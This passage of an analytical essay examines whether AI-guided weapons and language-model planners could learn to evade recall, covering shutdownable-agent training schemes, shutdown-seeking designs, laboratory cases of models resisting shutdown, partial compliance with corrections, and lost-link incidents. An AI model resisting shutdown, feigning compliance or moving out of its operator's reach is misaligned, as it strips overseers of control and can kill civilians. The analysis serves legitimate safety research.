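Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward designed to produce such agents. They call it DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent repeats the same task many times in a batch, and the reward for a given length of run falls each time the agent chooses that length. In their experiments the agent collects coins, and a coin of value c earns

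λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs in the batch had the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The most the agent could collect in a run of that length is m, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.9.

Suppose there are two possible lengths, and in its first ten runs the agent has chosen the long one eight times and the short one twice. For the eleventh run, (i − 1)/k is 5. Another long run would multiply the coin reward by 0.9³, or about 0.73, while a short run would multiply it by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. The short run would therefore earn nearly twice as much for the same share of the coins. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't tell which run of the batch it is in. Its best policy is to choose either length with equal probability, then collect as much as it can in the time it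 has.

In the main grid world, a run ended after 4 steps unless the agent pressed a button that added 4 more. The best available coin was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured *neutrality*, which is 1 when the agent is equally likely to choose either length and 0 when it always chooses the same one. They also measured *usefulness*, the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

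| Training reward | What the agents did | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward for coins | Pressed the button almost every time | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | Pressed the button about half the time | 0.99 | 0.90 |

DReST can be set much less precisely than a recall credit. In a simpler grid world, Thornley and colleagues stopped adjusting the reward for the most the agent could collect and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. At a neutrality of 0.5, the agent can still choose one length about 89% of the time, but Thornley and colleagues argue that even a biased random choice would plausibly be enough.

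According to Thornley and colleagues, the agent chooses at random only when it knows exactly how long each option will last. This matters because a weapon that chose at random whether to obey a recall would be useless. In the real world the agent chooses between uncertain prospects, and Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that under further conditions such an agent ignores how its actions change the odds of a longer or shorter run. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that took those effects into account to a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin, then pays to bias the coin.

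Under the proposal, the detour lowers the munition's score by 3 points for every possible time of recall. The munition does not factor in that the detour also makes an uninterrupted mission more likely, so it stays in contact. For this to work, designers would have to measure length by when a recall takes effect rather than by when the software stops running, because a successful strike destroys a loitering munition within seconds, while a recalled one may fly for another half hour.

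The argument that random choice leads to obedience also assumes that resisting shutdown always uses some of the agent's resources. Hiding behind a ridge does, but ignoring an order in the final dive doesn't, because the munition only has to carry on. Breaking off would take fuel and a hard turn. DReST therefore gives better reason to expect that a munition won't interfere with its radio link than that its policy will carry out the order. A separate autopilot that enforces the recall would fill this gap.

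Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. This matters for drones because one of the algorithms was PPO, which no theorem shows to be safely interruptible. The version on the forum LessWrong reports that agents trained with PPO reached a neutrality of 0.75 in grid worlds they had not seen. They also scored 11% higher on usefulness than agents trained with the ordinary reward, possibly because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

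The language-model test came closer to evasion. Each question let the model shift the odds towards a longer run by accepting a lower score at every possible length. After DReST training, the average probability of choosing this option fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. In an earlier version, the questions explicitly described the model as able to influence a human overseer, and the rate for a smaller Llama model fell from 91% to 47%. Halving interference is a promising research result, but a weapon that interfered with its operator in nearly half of such cases would still be unacceptable. The models were also small, and they were choosing between written options rather than controlling anything.

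The proposal does not rule out helpers that cannot be recalled. In the discussion on LessWrong, its defenders acknowledge this but argue that the easiest way for an agent to create helpers is to copy itself, and the copies would inherit its neutrality. They add that people would probably notice any attempts, because the agent would not give anything up to hide them. The argument about copying applies poorly to a planner that commands existing drones, since those run different software and may have been trained on an ordinary mission score.

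### What these designs cost in performance

Thorstad mainly objects that such agents give up too much performance. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. If the long run offered ten coins and the short one offered one, the neutral agent would average 5.5 coins and still get the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares it only with other runs of the same length.

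Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run.

*Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that total coins collected would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised that total would have to prefer longer runs, a preference the training aims to remove. Thornley replies that neutral agents can still be useful in ordinary situations, where they choose between uncertain prospects and pursue their goals as well as they can for each possible run length. Nobody has yet tested this directly, and *Towards shutdownable agents* lists it as future work. DReST agents learn about as quickly as ordinary ones, but this doesn't answer Thorstad,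 because it concerns training speed and not the coins that a trained agent forgoes.

The loss could be severe for a munition, because being shot down also ends a run. If designers treat every ending alike, a neutral munition will not spend fuel to dodge air defences, since surviving only makes a longer flight more likely, and an army would not buy such a weapon. Designers could instead make the munition neutral only about recalls and let it prefer survival to being shot down. It would then have to learn to treat the two differently even when the same manoeuvre, such as flying low behind a ridge, could avoid both.

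Utility indifference reduces performance less. A correctly compensated munition pursues its mission as if no recall will come, so it dodges missiles and chooses targets as well as one trained on mission points alone. It loses performance mainly when a recall does come, because it has not prepared for one. A fixed credit can do more harm if it is too high, because the munition then wastes missions by provoking recalls, and operators may respond by recalling it less often, including when a recall is needed.

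### Weapons that seek their own shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People would put an obstacle between the agent and its off switch, and remove the obstacle once the agent had done some useful work. Developers could train such an agent with a simple reward for pressing the switch, which Goldstein and Robinson consider much easier than calculating the exact compensation that utility indifference requires.

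The obstacle can also serve as a tripwire. If developers worry that an agent might learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown switch in a safe that can be opened only by hacking. An agent that learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down, so its developers would discover the skill before the agent did any harm.

A shutdown-seeking agent may try to manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by behaving badly on purpose. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can make misbehaviour an ineffective way to get shut down. One of their suggestions is a slow shutdown, which first cuts the agent's computing power so that it can do little but has not yet reached its goal. They accept that the approach may make an AI system less useful, and suggest using shutdown-seeking agents during development and other kinds in deployment. The deployed system would then lack the tripwire.

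The proposal fits a loitering munition badly. Goldstein and Robinson warn in a footnote that an AI system with access to a bomb might conclude that the best way to end itself is an explosion that also kills many people. A munition carries its own bomb, and diving into the nearest object would shut it down faster than flying home. Designers could reward only a shutdown that follows a safe landing, but the munition would then gain by getting itself recalled. An operator is most likely to recall a munition that is heading for civilians, so heading for civilians could become its quickest way to get the reward. A milder form of this incentive can arise whenever the credit for recall exceeds the value of the mission.

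A slow shutdown doesn't help much in this case. Reducing an aircraft's computing power in flight may bring it down in the wrong place. And if the aircraft dives to provoke a recall, but the operator hesitates or the link fails, it will carry out the attack.

The tripwire could be more useful before deployment, when no live weapon is involved. Developers of a language-model planner could train a version in simulation that is rewarded only for being shut down, and make shutdown possible only by tampering with the command link. If that version succeeded, they would know that a planner with similar abilities could interfere with a recall.

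## The case that real weapons lack the means or motive to evade

A weapon that could earn points by interfering with a recall might still never do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often overlook this possibility. In the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that some things, such as staying switched on, would help an agent reach almost any goal, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects to the inference. A person may have many uses for money and still not rob a bank, even with a guaranteed escape, because they also care about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

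In the earlier munition example, hiding behind a ridge raised the average score from 64 to 77 points. This shows that hiding is useful to the munition, but not that the munition will hide. A score that counts only destroyed targets includes no competing goals, such as fairness. Even so, a trained policy may not hide, because it repeats what its training reinforced rather than working out from the scoring rules what would raise its score. Training can reinforce hiding only if the agent has tried it.

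Thorstad also distinguishes wanting something from being willing to do anything to get it. Although most people pursue a salary, very few try to dominate the world. Similarly, a munition could learn to take a small detour that weakens its radio link without learning to do anything like attack its operator.

### Five conditions for learned evasion

For a mission-completion reward to teach a weapon to evade recall, all of the following have to be true:

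1. Recalls happen during training, and they lose the agent reward.
2. The learning method counts that loss against the earlier choices that left the agent open to recall.
3. The agent's actions can affect the link or the operator, and its inputs tell it enough to use them.
4. Exploration finds an evasive act often enough for training to reinforce it.
5. The habit survives the move from the simulator to the field.

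If any condition fails, the weapon does not learn evasion in this way, so a sceptic can accept the theory and still expect most weapons to obey. Manufacturers publish little about how they train armed systems, so much of the evidence comes from research vehicles, especially from the Norwegian agent for the THeMIS ground vehicle.

Madsen and colleagues trained that agent without recalls. Even a simulator that includes recalls may include too few for an agent to learn much from them. With one recall in five missions, the detour behind the ridge has a 13-point advantage, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 90 missions on each route. With one recall in 25, the advantage shrinks to 0.2 points, and detecting it would take about 340,000 missions on each route. A fast simulator can run that many, but almost any other change to the policy would affect its score more.

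A weapon could still resist a recall without having met one in training. The Norwegian agent, which was built to resist attackers, lost points whenever the vehicle stood still, so it learned to undo an attacker's stops, for instance by releasing the brake. Madsen and colleagues assumed that another system had already detected the attack, so the agent got no practice telling a hostile stop from a friendly one. If an operator halted the vehicle with the same brake, the agent would probably release it. In the larger of the two experiments, the agent could also restore the vehicle's correct heading and trajectory, so it might reverse an order to turn for home. The team did not test the agent against an operator's commands. Sending the stop command over a channel that the agent can't reach would avoid the problem.

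The learning method and the way the simulator records a recall determine whether the resulting loss affects earlier choices. Both Norwegian algorithms belong to the Q-learning family, in which an override does not affect earlier choices if the log contains the action actually carried out. With PPO, which is common in drone research, it probably does. Discounting weakens the effect further. At the Norwegian team's discount factor of 0.9, only about half a percent of the loss applies to a choice made 50 steps before the recall. If a weapon's manoeuvres come from hand-written rules or from imitating recorded flights, there is no reward for a recall to reduce.

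A system with a narrow set of actions cannot carry out most of the dramatic scenarios. The Norwegian agent had three actions in one experiment and six in the other, none involving the radio, and its vehicle followed a fixed path. A munition's learned policy might control only turns, climbs and speed, while separate software handles the radio and the warhead. Such a policy can affect the radio link only by changing where the munition flies.

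If the same ridge blocks the radio signal in every simulated mission, the policy can learn to fly there without any input about the radio. If the terrain varies, the policy needs a map or a reading of signal strength to tell which ridge will block the signal. Designers can withhold the signal reading, but a weapon that navigates by terrain needs the map.

Elaborate evasion is also hard to discover through exploration. If hiding takes ten correct steering commands in a row, and the policy has five commands to choose from at each step, random choices would produce the whole sequence about once in ten million attempts. The Norwegian results suggest how quickly learning gets harder. When Madsen and colleagues went from three components and three actions to six of each, the average score in test missions fell from −181 to −410 for Q-learning and from −108 to −262 for the deep Q-network. Missions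 in the harder version took more than 1,740 of the 1,800 steps allowed. These averages come from only three test missions each, and the attackers also had twice as many components to interfere with, but the agents were struggling to learn even the behaviour their designers wanted.

However, a policy can learn to fly behind a ridge without finding the tactic by random search. If the simulator includes air defences, training may teach the policy to fly low and behind cover to survive, and any recalls it misses as a result then reinforce the habit. The policy also doesn't need to discover any new behaviour to ignore an order in the final dive.

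Freezing a policy before use prevents it from learning new forms of evasion in the field, but the policy keeps any that it learned in training. How well these work depends on how closely the field resembles the simulator. Releasing a brake works much the same way in both, and the Norwegian agents did get the real vehicle moving again. Hiding from a radio signal depends on how terrain blocks and reflects radio waves, which a crude simulator may represent badly.

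Learned habits can also carry over to new settings in a distorted form. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A munition that learned to fly low because of air defences might keep flying low, and out of contact, even where there are no defences.

### An abort function outside the learned policy

Even a policy that has learned to ignore orders can't keep a mission going if other software decides when the mission ends. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the arms company Raytheon, describe such a design in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022). They drew on two decades of work that included sea trials of underwater robots. Their design divides control into three levels modelled on a ship's crew. The lowest carries out single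 commands, such as setting a rudder angle. The middle level runs largely scripted tasks, such as searching an area, and the top level, in the captain's role, decides which task comes next.

The top level is a flowchart in which each task has three exits: success, final failure and constraint. Final failure often leads to an abort. The robot takes the constraint exit when continuing would break a rule, such as one requiring it to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force. Designers could treat a recall as another constraint. Because the flowchart is explicit, software can check before launch that no possible path through it breaks a constraint.

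Brutzman and colleagues contrast this with machines that decide by reward. They think such machines risk putting a mission goal above ethical behaviour, especially when the machine has learned its policy. The case for evasion rests on the same concern, and they respond to it by keeping learned rewards out of the captain's role.

The proof assumes that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint, and it leaves out how the lower levels carry out a task. If the middle level were a learned policy, it could still fly a munition out of contact, so the top level would also need a rule for lost contact, such as ending the attack whenever contact stops.

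### What weapons tests are for

The Pentagon tests weapons between simulation and deployment. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023), Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, argues that if Hamilton's story of the rogue drone had been true, the test would have served its purpose, because militaries test new weapons to find unwanted behaviour. A drone that fired on its operator to gain points would fail the review required by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Its developers would then have to remove the fault or reduce the risk enough, and if they could do neither, the military should scrap the project.

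Wood also warns that public outrage over such failures could make weapons less safe. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications when their computers crashed at the international date line. The aircraft got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Wood suggests that if every error had brought calls to cancel the aircraft, the manufacturer might have kept it away from the date line and hidden the problem. A developer whose munition learned to evade recall in simulation could also be tempted to hide it.

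The F-22 example also counts against relying on tests, since the fault appeared on a real flight across the Pacific. Hamilton's drone would be easy to catch because it attacked its own operator. A munition that tends to fly low behind ridges, where terrain can block a recall signal, appears to be using good tactics, and it would pass any test that scored only hits on targets.

The qualities militaries want in their weapons can also conflict. Wood discusses two benchmarks from Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College, which test whether a machine can find new ways of fighting when it is badly equipped for its objective and whether it can justifiably depart from its orders to achieve a greater aim. Wood calls a drone that attacks its operator a clear failure, but adds that it is "reaching toward" the kind of initiative in the second benchmark. A buyer who selects weapons for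 initiative is selecting for machines that work around obstacles, which may include an operator's veto.

### Planners that already tend to finish tasks

The five conditions describe an agent that gets all its habits from a mission score. A language-model planner has habits from its general training, in which developers commonly reward it for completing tasks such as programming. So before any military buyer sees it, it may already tend to finish what it starts.

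This is the main reply to the sceptics, because it removes several of the obstacles. If the planner has already learned that unfinished work earns little, it doesn't need to have lost points to a recall in a weapons simulator. It can infer from general knowledge that a stop order will leave its task undone, so it doesn't need millions of random attempts to find an evasive act. It also has a far wider range of actions than the Norwegian agent, since it can give any order the connected machines accept and may write the reports its commander relies on.

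*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) contrasts newer systems with older machines. A drone that flies from waypoint to waypoint can't misinterpret an instruction, and a pre-programmed targeting system can't "absorb a correction", which means formally accepting it while changing little. Sahoo proposes to measure absorption by dividing the change in behaviour after a correction by the change the commander intended. A score of 1 means full compliance, and a score near 0 means the correction had almost no effect.

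In Sahoo's hypothetical example, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, so it scores 0.4. A planner could likewise acknowledge a recall but bring home only the drones it no longer needs.

In this example, an enemy has fed the drones false sensor data, and one drone disobeys because it has gathered more apparent confirmation than the others, not because it is pursuing a mission reward. A planner could likewise fail to carry out a recall because its assessment of the target outweighs the order, and its commander might not be able to tell this from a tendency to finish tasks. The example shows how such a failure would unfold but is not evidence that any real system has failed this way.

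### How far militaries use such planners in 2026

How much this reply matters depends on whether militaries let language models direct weapons. In the United States, the models in wide use mostly do office and intelligence work. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). WarClaw, from the start-up EdgeRunner AI, uses a model trained on military material to search databases, interpret intelligence reports and draft briefings (Defense One, 2026, *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*). This kind of work involves no weapon in flight that anyone could recall.

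Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is closer to the use of force. Its software agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the project, describes its planned scope as support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

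As long as commanders make every decision, Agent Network works under an approval rule and has no attack of its own to protect from recall. It could still affect what commanders approve through the options it presents or omits. Oversight of such agents may be limited. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme says that tracking every agent's performance across the department is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

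The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software for directing mixed fleets of uncrewed vehicles, is the programme most likely to put a planner between a commander and a weapon. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into machine actions. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsoring organisations, wanted commanders to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. Breaking Defense (2026) expected one of the main difficulties to be turning such commands into a detailed plan for several drones and adapting it as new information arrives. Each time the software replans, it can also take in a correction.

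Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI entered the contest. The Decoder described it as a six-month competition in five phases, from software development to real-world testing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its submission had been among those that succeeded. Newsroom America reported that on 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department still had no results to publish and promised to publish them when the challenge ended.

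Scout AI, whose Fury planner directed the demonstration strike on a truck, is at a similar stage. TechSpot reported that the company estimated it needed at least another year of development before deployment. These American programmes now use language models to advise people, while the planners that would command weapons are still in development. Evasion by a planner is therefore unlikely to explain a failed recall today, but this is little reassurance about weapons that enter service in the next few years.

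### What the laboratory findings mean for weapons

In laboratory tests, some language models have resisted shutdown to finish a task. Palisade Research reports that a model controlling a robot dog did so in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer priorities removed the behaviour in the cases they studied. In the simulated robot trials, however, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

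In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the best-known of these experiments, by Schlatter and colleagues. The models were solving maths problems, so no significant harm depended on whether they stopped. The evidence came from one study of one task. Once the instructions told the models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen, xAI's Grok 4, which still resisted 72% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell to 0% and its o3 to 2%. The fourth reason is the DeepMind result, which the researchers also obtained by explaining to the models why the shutdown was happening.

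The objection about a single task is now weaker, because Biyani and colleagues found some noncompliance, though at low rates, across several sets of tasks. The noncompliance was concentrated in one model, Grok 4, but that is only partly reassuring for weapons. A military may buy from any company that will supply it, and xAI, which makes Grok, is competing to build the orchestrator. However, results for Grok 4 are weak evidence about its successors.

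The test tasks were harmless, which is harder to interpret. Thorstad expects capable language models to weigh a goal against other values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes how Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its aim was to save lives. A planner that gives weight to lives might accept a recall meant to spare civilians more readily than an interruption to a maths test.

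Military buyers, however, may not want all of those values. Defense One reports that a paper co-written by EdgeRunner's founder, Tyler Saltsman, found that the best-known models reject military commands about 98% of the time. Saltsman sells an alternative, so he has an interest in that figure, but the demand for models that refuse less is real. Training a model to refuse less might weaken the regard for human life that Thorstad's argument depends on. It might also make the model follow military orders, including a recall, more reliably. Tests with maths problems and office tasks can't show which effect would be larger.

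Clarifying the priorities also works only for a system that understands instructions. A learned flight policy has no instructions to reword, and its priorities come entirely from its score. Thorstad accepts that rewards can go badly wrong when designers must reduce them to a simple formula. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad's optimism about capable language models therefore does not extend to a small policy rewarded for destroying targets. The better reasons to expect that policy to obey are its narrow range of actions and any abort function it can't override.

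A standing instruction that a recall outranks the mission would be easy to give a planner and would probably work in ordinary conditions, but in war an enemy would want it to fail. Sahoo points out that an enemy can plant false intelligence or hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, causing the agent to misinterpret a genuine command. Sahoo therefore places the final restrictions outside the agent, in separate software that limits the agent's tools when a running score of human control falls too low. Engineers could apply the same principle to a drone fleet by sending each recall directly to the drones as well as to the planner, and by having the drones reject any later order from the planner to resume the attack.

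## The case that faults, jamming and commanders' choices remove recall first

A recall sent straight to the drones works only if they can receive it, and some of the most autonomous weapons in use have no receiver. If designers leave out the radio, an enemy jams it or a software fault cancels the order, nobody can recall the weapon, whatever it learned in training. People can therefore find learned evasion plausible and still consider it a minor problem in practice.

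### Two attacks that nobody could have called off

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a small model aeroplane. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas that had struck the city and found video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. None of the about six drones in the group transmitted radio signals.

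The investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code for the kinds of object it attacked. Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left the software to choose the final target there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them.

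The drone's designers had left out the link that a recall needs, so no operator could have seen the people nearby through its camera or called it off. Training a system to recognise propane tanks doesn't require a mission-completion reward, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the drone learned to avoid contact.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three civilians' deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who represent one side in the war. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

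The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian attack is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) also presents it as an arms maker's claim. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "There is no connection to the drone at all" and adds that the company has not repeated the trial.

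If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones near Bakhmut shut off their links before attacking because someone had put them into "Terminator mode". Whoever chose that mode gave up the power to veto any attack that followed. To an observer who didn't know about that choice, the shutoff would look like a clear case of evasion.

### Why jamming favours weapons that finish alone

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a drone's receiver uses. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a drone flying towards a jammer receives its operator's signal less and less clearly. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the target, the jammer is beside it, and both transmit with equal power, the drone receives the two signals equally strongly at the halfway point. At 250 metres from the target, the distance in the opening example, the noise is about 1,500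 times stronger than the operator's signal.

Engineers can narrow the gap by using directional antennas or hopping between frequencies, but it still grows as the drone approaches. The link is therefore weakest in the final seconds, when a veto is most likely to matter.

Both armies have responded by letting software fly the last part of the attack. According to Meduza, machine vision has so far been used on a large scale only to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target recognition now works from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. At the Switchblade's sprint speed, a drone could fly about the last 19 seconds of an attack without its operator, up from about 6. The same study finds that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three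 to four times more likely to succeed.

The next step is to let software choose the target as well. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov described similar Ukrainian tests in Crimea.

Autonomous drones can still keep a communications link, however. TechSpot describes another Russian drone, the MS001, which picks its own targets and can keep going despite satellite-navigation jamming, according to a Ukrainian general. The wreckage of one included a radio modem.

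Radio silence doesn't have to rule out recall either. An enemy can locate a drone by its transmissions, but a drone can receive orders without transmitting. A one-way channel would let headquarters call off an attack because of a ceasefire, or because a lookout had seen civilians. The operator would have no video from the drone, and the order would still have to get through the jamming and be verified as genuine. But a drone with no antenna for its operator's signals can't receive even these orders.

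### Faults that broke the chain of command

Operators were losing control of uncrewed craft long before learned evasion became a concern. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing more than a tonne, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that its program should have brought it back to base, but it flew north-west instead. It travelled 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed it.

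The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) explains that a command from the helicopter's operators apparently arrived just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, which was meant to bring it home, and made it abandon the routine. The helicopter obeyed once the second station made contact. A policy that had learned to ignore recalls would probably have ignored that station too.

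In September 2009, the Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) states that a crewed aircraft brought the Reaper down in a remote area because it was on course to leave Afghan airspace, but gives no cause for the loss of control. Four months earlier, a Predator had lost the link that carried data from the aircraft to its ground station, and it never came back. The U.S. Air Force (2009) reported that the head of the accident investigation could not determine why.

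On 23 June 2025, during Navy tests of drone boats, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a Californian harbour when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not say whether a person sent the command or a malfunction caused it.

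A few weeks later, another drone boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, attributes both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. A recall sent through a language-model planner would also have to pass between separate systems, and could get lost there even if the planner and the drone both worked as intended.

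None of these craft was trying to keep a mission going. Where the cause is known, the fault lay in how commands reached the machine or how its software handled them. The other cases are harder to use as evidence. They show that investigators can't always explain why an aircraft failed to return, even when it belonged to their own air force, but they don't suggest evasion.

### What a weapon should do when the link fails

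Links often fail, so designers have to decide in advance what an uncrewed aircraft will do without one. The Register notes that most circle where they are, and that operators almost always regain control soon afterwards. Others fly home, as the Fire Scout should have done. Designers of loitering munitions also have to decide whether an attack that has already begun should continue if the link is lost.

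Armies use a *commander's intent*, a statement of what an operation should achieve, so that subordinates can act sensibly when orders can't reach them. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute cites proposals to give machines an equivalent. Before launch, the commander would set geographical boundaries, limits on which targets the weapon may recognise as valid, and rules for aborting. The commander would also specify when a weapon that has lost contact may continue, wait, change route or attack.

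Abort rules can replace some recalls. A rule that ends the mission at noon will enforce a noon ceasefire even if jamming blocks every message. But an abort rule, like a mission score, covers only problems that someone described in advance, and the munition's software must also detect them when they occur.

Oktenli is mainly concerned with how slowly permission to attack should return once the link does. Suppose an enemy repeatedly jams for eight seconds and stops for two. If permission returns as soon as the link does, the munition is allowed to attack for two seconds in every ten, and the enemy could time those two seconds for when the munition has a decoy in view. If the link must first hold for five seconds, permission never returns.

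Oktenli divides the design of a recovery rule into four parts:

1. Designers list what must be true before the weapon may take each kind of action, such as tracking a target or attacking it. The conditions might cover the state of its sensors, the accuracy of its position and whether its operator is available.
2. They set separate conditions for losing a permission and regaining it. One clear image should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted ones.
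3. They tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They record which permissions the weapon holds from moment to moment, and check whether interference can make it regain one too early.

One obvious objection is that an enemy could protect an area by jamming it continuously. Oktenli replies that letting the weapon attack anyway would not defeat the jamming, and would only treat uncertainty as permission to attack. However, Oktenli would let some weapons keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent sensors agreed. This exception weakens the protection, because the weapon could still attack those targets after losing the link, when the operator could no longer veto the attack.

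Recovering from a lost link also creates problems for human crews. In a later Reaper accident, U.S. Air Force investigators found that the aircraft lost its uplink as it touched down and began its own lost-link procedure, climbing away for another attempt. The crew did not carry out their part of the procedure or check the throttle and pitch settings. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was stalling but over-controlled it and made the stall worse. An operator who regains contact with a munition in its final dive would have far less time to work out what it was doing.

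A strict lost-link rule has a further advantage if designers include it in the training simulator. If the munition loses permission to attack whenever it loses contact, the mission score rewards the policy for staying in contact. The policy might then learn to climb when the signal weakens, whereas a munition that was merely indifferent to recall would have no incentive to do so.

### Radio silence learned for survival

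A policy can learn to avoid contact even if its training never includes a recall. Suppose air defences shoot down 30% of munitions that take the open route and 10% of those that fly behind the ridge. Those that survive earn 80 points on average, and the detour again loses 3 points for the extra time and fuel.

The open route then earns 0.7 × 80 = 56 points, while the route behind the ridge earns 0.9 × 80 − 3 = 69. Training favours the ridge route by 13 points because the ridge blocks radar and gunfire. The ridge also happens to block the operator's signal, so the operator can't recall the munition. Recall could also be lost if a policy controlled its own radio and learned that munitions get shot down more often when they transmit.

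For the people near the target, this has the same effect as learning to hide from the operator, but the cause matters because it determines which remedies work. If operators recall one mission in five and the munition earns nothing for obeying, the open route yields only 44.8 points, and the ridge's advantage grows to about 24. Recall credit that fully offset each lost mission would bring the open route back to 56 points, but the ridge would still be 13 points better, so the munition would still be out of contact.

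Designers could deduct more than 13 points for losing contact, but the munition would then fly into air defences to stay within reach of its operator. A relay drone above the ridge would let the munition stay in contact while avoiding the air defences, as long as the enemy didn't shoot the drone down. In this example, better radio coverage would do more to preserve recall than any change to how the score treats recalls.

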